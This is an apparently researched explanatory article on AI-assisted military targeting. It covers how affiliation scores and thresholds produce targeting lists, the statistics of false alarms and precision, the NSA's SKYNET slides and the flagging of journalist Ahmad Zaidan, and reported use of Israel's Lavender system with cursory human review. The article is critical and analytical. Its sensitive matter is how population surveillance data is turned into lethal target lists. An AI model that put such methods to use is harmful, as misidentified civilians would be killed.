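# Probability scores and thresholds in AI-assisted military targeting, and whether human review can still be meaningful

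## How a score becomes a targeting recommendation

AI-assisted targeting uses artificial intelligence to help a military decide whom or what to attack. Some militaries and intelligence agencies have used it to search whole populations for members of armed groups. A machine-learning model finds statistical patterns in past examples and uses them to give each person an affiliation score, a number for how likely they are to belong to the group. Officials choose a threshold, and the software flags everyone whose score reaches it. The best-known reported case is Lavender, a tool for Gaza that the Israeli military has acknowledged only in general terms, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

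The cutoff in such a system turns a wide range of probabilities into a yes or no. This raises the questions of what information the cutoff hides and whether reviewers, who often check many flags quickly, can make up for what is hidden. Much of the evidence on real systems comes from leaked documents and anonymous sources, and the militaries concerned dispute some of it.

Militaries want these systems because their analysts cannot read all the data they collect. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform, did with 20 people in 2022 what had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI tools can cut hours or days of work to seconds. Israeli officers have said publicly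 that they could now produce in days as many targets as had once taken a year, according to a September 2024 Human Rights Watch question-and-answer document on four Israeli tools. None of these figures shows how many of the targets were correct.

### From data to strike

Published military doctrines divide targeting into phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense them to four: setting goals, identifying and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and repeat. Scoring people is part of the second phase.

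The first step is to collect data on a large population, most of whom have no connection to any armed group. The data typically includes phone records, contacts, online groups and addresses. Human Rights Watch concluded that the Israeli tools apparently rely on continuous surveillance of all Palestinian residents of Gaza.

The model then needs examples to learn from. An intelligence agency usually has a list of people whom it already believes to be members, but no matching list of confirmed civilians. It can instead use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a model on the listed members and a large population whose status is unknown. In February 2023 the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a tool of this kind for finding suspected militants. Human Rights Watch believes that it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.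 Any mistake in the list of members affects everything that follows. If the agency counts employees of a banned charity as members, the model will learn to look for people who resemble those employees.

The model compares features, which are characteristics a computer can record and count. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, gave examples such as belonging to a chat group with a suspected militant, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Both are ambiguous. Civilians in a war zone, for example, also lose phones and flee their homes.

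In training, the model gives weight to features, alone or in combination, that are more common among the known members than in the rest of the population. It then combines the weights into one score per person, which measures how closely that person resembles the known members. To turn the score into a probability of membership, the agency must also estimate how many members the unlabelled population contains, which it does not know.

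An officer sets the threshold, and everyone who scores at or above it goes on a list. A human analyst is then supposed to review each name and accept or reject it, ideally with corroboration, meaning evidence that comes from neither the score nor the data behind it.

Someone must then find the person, often by locating their phone. Human Rights Watch considers this method too inaccurate for a precision attack. Cell tower estimates are coarse, and people swap handsets and numbers in an emergency. The military must also estimate how many bystanders the attack would harm, because the law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Phone data can inform this estimate too. Journalists described an Israeli system that tracked more than a million phones across 620 blocks of Gaza to estimate how many residents had left each block. Human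 Rights Watch warned that power cuts and damaged networks could make an occupied block look empty.

The final steps are a commander's approval and the strike itself. Errors in the different steps are largely separate, so a correct score does not protect against a wrong location. A strike aimed at a real member of the group can still hit a house he left the day before, or one containing three families that the estimate left out.

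### Scoring people and detecting objects

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes some systems that detect objects and others that use a person's contacts to predict characteristics such as links to a terrorist organisation or seniority within it. The Israeli military reportedly has one tool, Lavender, that rates people and another, The Gospel, that lists buildings and other structures.

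If software marks a shape in an aerial image as a tank, the analyst reviewing it can look at the same image and see whether it is one. Membership of an armed group is harder to check because it depends on a person's role and relationships and is sometimes disputed. The analyst who opens the file may find only more of the phone data the software used.

Buildings fall in between, since anyone can see a building but its use can change. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, discuss the US strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 157 people. News reports indicate that AI systems played a part in the operation and that intelligence staff already knew some database entries for Minab were out of date. The Pentagon had given no official account by mid-July. If the reports are right, the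 fault lay in an old record about a place, which a current check of the site could have exposed, but no equivalent check exists for a score based on a person's contacts.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software that scores people is an AI decision support system, which recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system, by contrast, as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Russian V2U drone is a reported example of an autonomous weapon. It can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without a radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons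 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

Blanchard and Bruun point out that if an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks him unless something intervenes. The same mistake in a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. This is the main reason to regard decision support as the safer technology, but it holds only if that person would notice the mistake.

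A system's legal category also affects whether it needs senior approval. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts systems that are not weapons, so software that only produces a list of names appears to fall outside it. If an operator then fires a missile at someone on the list, the missile is at most semi-autonomous, because the operator formally selected the target. The classification is the same whether the operator investigated the name for a week or approved it in half a minute.

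For this reason, several researchers distrust the word "support". Nadibaidze and colleagues use it because it is the common term, but warn that some of these systems seem to reduce the human role in decisions. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, although militaries tend to present them as mere aids.

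A single machine can also fall on either side of the boundary, depending on its mode. The US Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. The Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The new text describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 definitions could change.

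### Counting the errors

How much work the human reviewer has to do depends on how often the flags are wrong, which is hard to judge by intuition. In an invented example, a military scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 belong to the armed group. At the chosen cutoff, the system wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members and misses 20 percent of members.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
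| Flagged | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 980,100 | 982,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of the scored population that belongs to the group, here 1 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-members whom the system flags, here 9,900 of 990,000, or 1 percent. The miss rate is the share of members whom it fails to flag, here 2,000 of 10,000, or 20 percent. Precision is the share of flagged people who are members, here 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45 percent, so more than half of the people flagged are not members.

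The same system can have a 1 percent false alarm rate and only 45 percent precision because the first is a share of all non-members and the second is a share of all flagged people. One percent of the 990,000 non-members is 9,900 people, which is more than the 8,000 members the system flags correctly. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The system classifies 988,100 of the million people correctly, or 98.8 percent, but a system that flagged nobody would classify 99 percent correctly.

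Precision therefore depends on the population as much as on the software. If the military ran the same system, with the same two error rates, in a place where 10 percent of people were members, about 90 percent of its flags would be correct. If only one person in a thousand were a member, about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. Good precision on a sample with many known members is weak evidence of good precision across a whole city.

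Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, sets out the general rule in a study of the scores that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit violence before trial. The central quantity is the likelihood ratio: the share of members whom the system flags, divided by the share of non-members whom it flags. In the table that is 80 percent divided by 1 percent, or 80. With *b* for the base rate and *L* for the likelihood ratio,

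precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (1 / *L*)).

For flags to be right half the time at a base rate of 1 percent, members must be 99 times as likely to be flagged as non-members. For flags to be right nine times in ten, members must be 891 times as likely to be flagged. The invented system's ratio of 80 falls just short of the first figure, but it is a generous assumption by the standards of real tools that predict human conduct. Pollanen puts the ratio for current pretrial instruments at roughly 2 to 6, which would give a precision of between 2 and 6 percent at a 1 percent base rate. Courts and militaries predict different things from different data, so the comparison does not show how well any military system performs.

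Scores are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that of 1,000 people with a score of 80 percent, 800 are members. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, for example if only half the people it scores at 95 percent are members. Statisticians can correct this by rescaling the scores. But Pollanen proves that any rescaling that keeps everyone in the same order leaves the same people above the corresponding cutoff, so a reviewer sees more accurate probabilities for the same list of people, including anyone wrongly on it.

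Moving the threshold does change the list. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent but raises the miss rate from 20 to 50 percent. The system now flags 5,000 members and 990 non-members, and precision rises to about 83 percent. It wrongly flags 8,910 fewer people but misses 3,000 more members. Reducing both kinds of error at once takes better data or a better model. Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about how many people it is acceptable to flag wrongly to avoid missing one member, which the software cannot determine.

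A military under attack has an obvious reason to choose the looser setting. *Would you mind being watched by machines?*, *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025)

A paper on privacy in data mining makes the general point that a search for very rare and very dangerous people has to avoid misses, so it will catch many innocent people, and a second step must then narrow the list. In AI-assisted targeting, that second step is human review. For the list in the table, reviewers would have to find the 9,900 wrong names among 17,900 without discarding the 8,000 right ones. A reviewer who sees only the phone records behind the score has little new information to help do this.

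## What an affiliation score measures: the NSA's SKYNET experiment

Because an affiliation score measures resemblance to known members, a person can score highly without being one. A taxi driver who regularly takes a militant from one city to another leaves much the same trail of phone locations as the militant does. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* argues that even belonging to a suspect network is not a sufficient basis for targeting someone, because the legal test depends largely on what the person does.

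The most detailed public evidence on such scores concerns SKYNET, a programme of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a secret NSA presentation dated 5 June 2012, describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders among Pakistan's phone users. The Intercept (2015), a US news site, published the slides, which Edward Snowden had leaked.

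### Seven phones and 55 million

The analysts worked with metadata, which records where a phone is and which numbers it contacts but not what anyone says. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They looked for "different people using phones in similar ways" rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects, and described each phone by 80 features. Known couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical phones because couriers travel more. A second leaked presentation, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists other behaviour of interest to the agency: travelling between Peshawar and Lahore, frequently changing SIM card or handset, and receiving calls but making none.

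The analysts had seven examples of courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM card's identity. Two of the phones could have belonged to one man, although press reports called the seven examples seven known terrorists. For comparison, the analysts drew 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed none belonged to a courier.

The NSA had only seven courier phones as examples, so it tested the method by cross-validation. It trained a model on six of them and the random phones, then checked how highly the model scored the seventh. It repeated this until each courier phone had been left out once.

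The analysts' first model averaged the features of the known courier phones and scored every other phone by its distance from that average. At a cutoff that caught half the courier phones, it also flagged 20 percent of the random ones. The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. At a cutoff that also caught half the courier phones, the random forest flagged only 0.18 percent of the random ones.

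To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports. They kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. With these phones added to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent at the same miss rate.

This improvement is hard to interpret. A phone number in a report about couriers may belong to a courier's brother or landlord. The analysts also chose the new examples partly for their travel, so the model learned from phones that already fitted the analysts' idea of a courier. Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got slightly worse, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each test phone's position in the ranking, so higher is better. The closing slide gives the 0.008 percent rate alongside a mean reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which matches the earlier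 model's.

### From error rates to people

Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent means about 99,000 phones wrongly flagged, and a rate of 0.008 percent means about 4,400. The number of people wrongly flagged would be somewhat different, since some people own several phones and others share one.

Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not state. If there were 2,000, each with one phone, and both models missed half of them, each model would flag 1,000 couriers. The original model would also flag 99,000 other people, giving a precision of 1 percent. The model with the added training data would flag 4,400 others, giving a precision of about 18.5 percent. Other assumptions give very different results.

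| Assumed couriers | Precision at a 0.18% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.008% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 69% |

Both models are excellent detectors by the standards of the previous section. The likelihood ratio is about 278 for the original model and 6,250 for the later one, against 80 for the invented system. Precision is low because 2,000 couriers among 55 million phones is a base rate of one in 27,500. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, point out that a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent would be exceptionally good in a spam filter. But spam is far more common among emails than couriers are among phone users, and a false alarm in a spam filter only makes someone miss an email.

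The widely circulated figure of 99,000 is the number of phones the original model would wrongly flag if the NSA applied that cutoff to the whole population. The slides do not show that the NSA did this. When the analysts ran their models on all 55 million phones, they reported on the 500 with the highest scores, which is a far stricter cutoff.

### How far the test can be trusted

Seven phones are too few to measure a miss rate. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the reported 50 percent must mean roughly three or four misses. If the model missed three of seven, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 10 to 82 percent. With 2,000 couriers and 4,400 wrong flags, that range alone would put precision anywhere from about 8 to 29 percent. The calculation also treats the seven phones as a random sample of courier phones, but they were the ones the NSA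 knew about.

The lower false alarm rate has a similar weakness. If the analysts measured it on 100,000 phones, as the slides indicate, 0.008 percent is eight wrongly flagged phones. A count that small can vary a lot by chance, so the number of wrong flags among 55 million phones could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

Patrick Ball, who led research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in Ars Technica in 2016. He said that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train its model on, and that the results would be worthless if it had trained and tested the model on the same records. Cross-validation addresses the second problem, because the analysts scored each of the seven phones with a model that had not been trained on it, but the number of examples was still small. Ball told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm, but that the training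 data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the system did not appear to have been tried on new data. A convincing trial would have used couriers whom the agency identified later and by other means.

As further evidence, the analysts noted that 21 of the 500 phones the later model scored highest were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had selected them for surveillance, as were 6 of the top 100. Random selection would have produced 0.64 and 0.13 on average, so the model did 46 times better than chance in the top 100. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track".

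A difference that large is unlikely to be luck. It suggests that the score can pick out phones that interest the NSA, but it doesn't show that the score finds couriers. If the chance figures cover all 55 million phones, the agency was already monitoring roughly 70,000 of them, and their users cannot all have been couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to The Intercept, the tasked phones visible on the slide include some linked to Pakistan's own spy agency and one whose user the NSA described only as "Sikh Extremist". The tasked phones may also overlap with the training data, since numbers in intelligence reports are likely to be under surveillance already. The evidence for the original model is weaker still, because its claimed sevenfold improvement in the top 100 rests on a single phone.

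The other 479 phones in the top 500 were not tasked. The analysts noted that many untasked phones had interesting travel patterns but reported no investigation of who was using them, so each could be a discovery or a false alarm.

### Learning without confirmed civilians

The NSA had no confirmed examples of people who were not couriers, so its task was positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

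The simplest approach is to treat everyone without a label as a non-member, as the NSA did with its random phones. Bekker and Davis call this the most naive assumption, though a common one. The assumption probably had little effect on the 0.18 percent estimate because couriers were so rare. If there were 2,000, a random sample of 100,000 phones would contain about four of theirs. Where members are common, the same assumption mislabels many of them as civilians in the model's training data.

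Better methods allow for hidden members, but they only work if the agency knows how many there are. An agency can count the people on its list, but that count depends on both the total number of members and the fraction the agency has identified, and the agency cannot separate the two using the data.

Suppose an agency has a list of 1,000 known members in a population of a million. There might be 2,000 members in total, of whom it knows half, or 20,000, of whom it knows one in twenty. Suppose also that 4 percent of the people with a certain pattern of phone use are on the list. If the agency knows half of all members, about 8 percent of the people with that pattern are members. If it knows one in twenty, about 80 percent are. The training data and the model's ranking of people are the same in both cases. The agency can therefore rank people by how closely they resemble its known members,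 but it cannot tell whether a given score means an 8 percent or an 80 percent probability of membership.

Even this calculation assumes that the list is a random sample of all members. Bekker and Davis discuss why labeled examples often aren't a random sample. Patients with severe symptoms, for instance, are more likely to be diagnosed. Similarly, an intelligence agency is more likely to know about members who are careless with their phones. A model trained on those members will tend to find similar people and miss more careful ones. Its measured miss rate will also be too low, because it is tested on the same kind of member. If the list is a random sample, analysts can estimate the miss rate from it, but they still need to work out how many members there are before they can estimate precision.

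They can do so only by adding assumptions. The strongest is that members and non-members never look alike in the data, so anyone who resembles a known member is one. A weaker one is that some recognisable subgroup consists entirely of members. If 30 percent of that subgroup is on the list, the agency can infer that the list contains roughly 30 percent of all members, again provided the list is a random sample. Both assumptions are hard to defend for phone records, because relatives, drivers and reporters may share the movements and contacts of the people being sought.

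*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) proves how much depends on such assumptions. When no available model separates the two groups perfectly and the share of members is unknown, no method can guarantee an error rate close to that of the best available model. The strongest possible guarantee is that error rate multiplied by the ratio of the larger group to the smaller. If 1 percent of people are members, the ratio is 99. For 2,000 couriers among 55 million phones, it is about 27,500, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. A real system may do much better than this worst case, but its training data cannot show that it does.

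An agency could get direct evidence by investigating a random sample of flagged people through sources unrelated to the score. The SKYNET slides report no such investigation. Human Rights Watch, writing about the Israeli tools, considers positive-unlabelled learning inadequate for identifying lawful military targets.

### The case of Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief and had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. It identifies him as the probable user of the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. Some later accounts, including Hosni and Vulpiani's, give him the highest score of all, but the slide does not state this. The slide also gives his number on a US terrorism watch list, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

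Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, told The Intercept that he had known Zaidan for well over a decade and considered him a first-class reporter. Files from bin Laden's compound also support Zaidan's denial. In August 2010 bin Laden discussed a documentary that Zaidan was planning and told his deputies not to get involved in how it was run. The NSA declined to explain the designation, and the presentation contains no evidence for it.

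Zaidan's work explains the score well enough. He travelled to places where militants operated and met people who carried messages for al-Qaeda. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face gave him a cassette recording of bin Laden. Zaidan told The Intercept (*Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015) that journalists are go-betweens for parties that are not talking to each other. Couriers are go-betweens too, and phone metadata does not record why someone travelled. Hosni and Vulpiani observe that Zaidan was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda if the word covers interviews with its leader, but not necessarily if it means pursuing the group's aims.

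The Intercept inferred from Zaidan's watch-list entry that the government already had a file on him before SKYNET scored him. If officials had listed him because of his contacts and travel, a high score would rest on the same evidence as the entry, and an analyst could mistake the agreement between them for independent confirmation.

"If you are Al Qaeda, it means they can eliminate you," Zaidan told The Intercept. He later sued the US government, alleging that SKYNET had led officials to put him on a kill list. A federal judge dismissed his claim because he had not plausibly connected SKYNET's list to the kill list. Another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, brought the same suit after surviving several air strikes in Syria, and the D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, also ordered his claim dismissed for lack of standing. The rulings concerned whether the men could sue, so they did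 not establish how the government had used SKYNET.

### The dispute over killings

In February 2016, Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup argued in Ars Technica that SKYNET might have contributed to the deaths of innocent people. They quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata." The Intercept reported that other Snowden documents show the United States often identified drone targets partly through metadata and phone tracking. Grothoff and Porup reasoned that with error rates like SKYNET's, many of the dead could have been wrongly identified.

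Critics replied that nothing tied this particular model to a strike. Martin Robbins questioned in the Guardian whether, and how, SKYNET had informed targeting decisions. Just Security's article said metadata analysis was much more likely to have been one of several sources available to analysts and commanders. The US also had a reason to leave couriers alive, since the CIA had found bin Laden by tracking one.

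Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* put the number of people killed by US drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994. The most extreme version of the accusation, that the United States killed everyone SKYNET flagged, therefore cannot be true if the cutoff produced 99,000 false alarms. Some of the dead may still have first come to the NSA's attention through a score. Hayden's remark is good evidence that metadata mattered in strikes, but not that SKYNET's scores did.

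The slides describe preliminary results and conclude that "much remains" to be done. They do not show whether the NSA put the model into regular use, what cutoff it would have chosen, or whether anyone died because of a score.

The second presentation partly describes what analysts were meant to do after a phone stood out. It treats the courier models as one tool among several and calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise travel reports. The analyst was to look for common routes and meeting places, shared contacts and shared handsets, then repeat these steps for any new phones and compare the results with other known and suspected phones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from phone records. An analyst who followed these steps for Zaidan would probably have found more meetings with militants, because Zaidan's job involved meeting them.

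## Lavender: how a threshold was set, moved and checked

The SKYNET slides describe a model under test but do not show whether anyone used it. People who say they used Lavender's scores in a war have described what they did with them, but little is public about how Lavender was tested.

The fullest account is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. The Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published it in April 2024. Its sources are six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and said they had worked directly with AI tools for generating targets. The Washington Post later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's systems, many of them also anonymous, for an investigation that the NZ Herald republished. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the central allegations.

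### The plan for a target machine

Yossi Sariel wrote his 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*, during a sabbatical at the US National Defense University and published it under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." He took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021. He wrote that people are too slow to produce enough targets per day in wartime, however many of them an army assigns to the task. He called this a "human bottleneck" and said it occurs both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them.

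Sariel's remedy was a "target machine". People would choose its first features, and the machine would later find more features by itself in phone contacts, photographs, social media and battlefield reports. He expected such machines to produce tens of thousands of targets, with humans still deciding whether to attack. Such a machine finds targets faster but leaves more of them waiting for approval.

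The old method was slow partly because of its checks. Three people told the Post that analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources and keep the information current. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. Aviv Kohavi, the chief of staff who appointed Sariel, later said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day.

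The system in Kohavi's comparison was the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which suggests buildings, tunnels and other physical objects for an analyst to examine. The IDF announced in November 2023 that the system had helped to hit 12,000 targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine treats the Gospel and Lavender as separate systems, whereas the Post describes the Gospel as an umbrella system that draws on other programs' estimates. The Post's sources date Lavender to 2020, while +972's sources describe it as a tool developed for the current war.

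A system that worked much like Lavender was in use by May 2021, during an 11-day war with Hamas. "Colonel Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described it in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, and +972 Magazine obtained a recording and the slides. He credited the system with finding commanders of Hamas missile squads and stressed that "people of flesh and blood" take the decisions in the end. He also said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," which confirms that officers chose the cutoff. None of +972's sources gave its numerical value.

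### Every rank becomes a target

Before the war, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the IDF reserved the term "human target" for senior militants whom it was prepared to kill at home even if civilians were there. Officers first had to "incriminate" each one by cross-checking the evidence of his rank, finding his address and contact details, and establishing when he was home. This took a long time, but the list held only a few dozen names.

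On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The sources said that the military then declared every member of Hamas's armed wing a human target, regardless of rank. The list now had to cover tens of thousands of people, and the military did not know who the junior members were because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. By this account, the military first decided to bomb low-ranking men and then needed software to identify them. The score therefore mattered most for the men about whom the military had the least other information.

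Lavender analyses data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Neither +972 nor the Post reports whether the ratings were calibrated.

At first officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas, which is an estimate of precision at the cutoff then in use. Based on that result, about two weeks into the war, the military gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. From then on, the sources said, officers were essentially to treat a flag as an order. They did not have to read the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone.

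Four of the sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. One of them, a senior officer whom the article calls B., said this was a peak and that the number kept changing with the cutoff. The figure counts people flagged, and nobody has reported how many of them the military killed. The IDF denied that a kill list existed.

The sources differ on how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One source, E., said that it lasted only a week or two and that the military stopped it mainly to save bombs. If so, much of that bombing took place before the sweeping approval. Another source said that officers began to track everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks into the war, when ground forces entered Gaza, which implies a much longer campaign. Both may be right about their own units.

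### How the list grew

B. also gave the clearest account of how the cutoff moved. Superiors "really shouted" for more targets, and on days when too few people had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The cutoff therefore depended partly on how quickly the military had used up the previous list, so a man whose rating was just too low one day could become a target the next, even if nothing about him had changed.

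Rehak, a computer scientist, makes a stronger claim in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about his and Woodcock's legal research (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026). He says the military lowered the cutoff until it had the number of targets it wanted for the aircraft still available. That is his reading of the press reports. B. spoke of pressure and a lower threshold, but not of matching the list to the aircraft.

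The list also grew when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly. B. said this happened at times, and that Lavender then flagged civil defence workers and police officers. B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

A model learns this kind of definition from its training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. He argued that even someone who considered ministry employees legitimate targets should expect a model trained on people with civilian jobs to select more civilians by mistake.

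Lowering the cutoff adds people from further down the same ranking, so a reviewer who saw the ratings would at least know that the new names were weaker matches. Broadening the definition changes the ranking itself, so a rescue worker can receive a very high rating because of his job, and a reviewer can't tell that from the number.

The definition of "operative" also determines what counts as a mistake. An officer checking a sample would mark a flagged policeman as an error if the word meant a fighter, and as correct if it meant anyone working for Hamas. +972 Magazine describes the 90 percent figure in one place as accuracy in identifying people affiliated with Hamas, and in another as accuracy in identifying members of its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so many people affiliated with it were not in its military wing.

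People could also loosen definitions without software. Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises testimony that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published in October 2026. A former intelligence officer told Haaretz that reservists with no intelligence background had joined the military's Targeting Directorate to look for minor targets, and that they marked anyone who displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook or identified with the group there. The officer said some of those people were fighters, but "small fry".

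+972's sources mention no second measurement like the one based on the sample of several hundred, either when the cutoff changed or when the definition did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, also finds no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

### The reported errors

+972 Magazine's sources named several groups whom Lavender sometimes flagged by mistake:

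- police and civil defence workers, whose communication patterns could resemble those of known operatives;
- relatives of militants;
- residents with the same name and nickname as an operative;
- people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

Police officers and militants' relatives were flagged by mistake because they resembled militants, which is probably also why Ahmad Zaidan scored high in the SKYNET test. Shared names and second-hand phones lead to mistaken identity. The model may correctly link a name or phone to a militant but flag someone else who has the same name or now uses the phone.

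B. thought that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because phones changed hands. An operative would give his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the military would bomb that person in his house with his family. Another source said that during war people in Gaza change phones all the time, lose them, or hand them to a friend or a wife. Frequent changes of phone could also raise a person's rating, so the war could make ordinary residents look more suspicious while making it harder to tell who was using which phone.

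Some cases have no clear answer. The same source asked whether someone counts as an operative if he helps Hamas without drawing a salary, or if he used to belong and has left. A model trained to count such people as operatives will produce scores that look as precise as those of a model trained to exclude them.

Problems with the underlying data may add to these errors. Former senior officers told the Post that an internal audit had found some of the military's Arabic-language tools inaccurate because they did not recognize key slang. Hamas operatives often said "batikh" (watermelon) when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. The Post does not report that these particular tools fed into Lavender's ratings.

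### Three accounts of the review

All sides agree that a person stood between Lavender's output and a strike. They disagree about what that person did.

| | +972 Magazine's sources | The Post's sources | IDF (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per name | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | Three minutes to five hours | No figure |
| What the reviewer checked | That the target was male | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, later one, sometimes none; at times only that the target was male | Whether the person meets the legal definition of a target |
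| Role of Lavender's output | Practically an order | A starting point for intelligence work that soldiers sometimes skipped | A database that helps analysts and can never be the sole basis for a target |

The figure of 20 seconds comes from B., who said he handled dozens of names a day this way and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He said the staff made fuller checks at first but dropped them once the system seemed to be "getting it right" most of the time. After that, they only confirmed that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice pointed to a mistake.

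Such a check can catch the error when an operative's phone has passed to a woman, but not when it has passed to his son or brother, which is the mistake B. called common. It also misses the error when Lavender has wrongly marked a policeman, a male relative or a man who shares an operative's name. The sources themselves said that nothing in the procedure would reveal that a man Lavender had marked was a civilian.

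Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target." B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, he added, and "the machine did it coldly." His argument has some force as a case for using a machine to restrain people's judgement, because an angry reviewer may be worse than none. But the officers describe a system in which nobody was in a position to stop the machine's mistakes.

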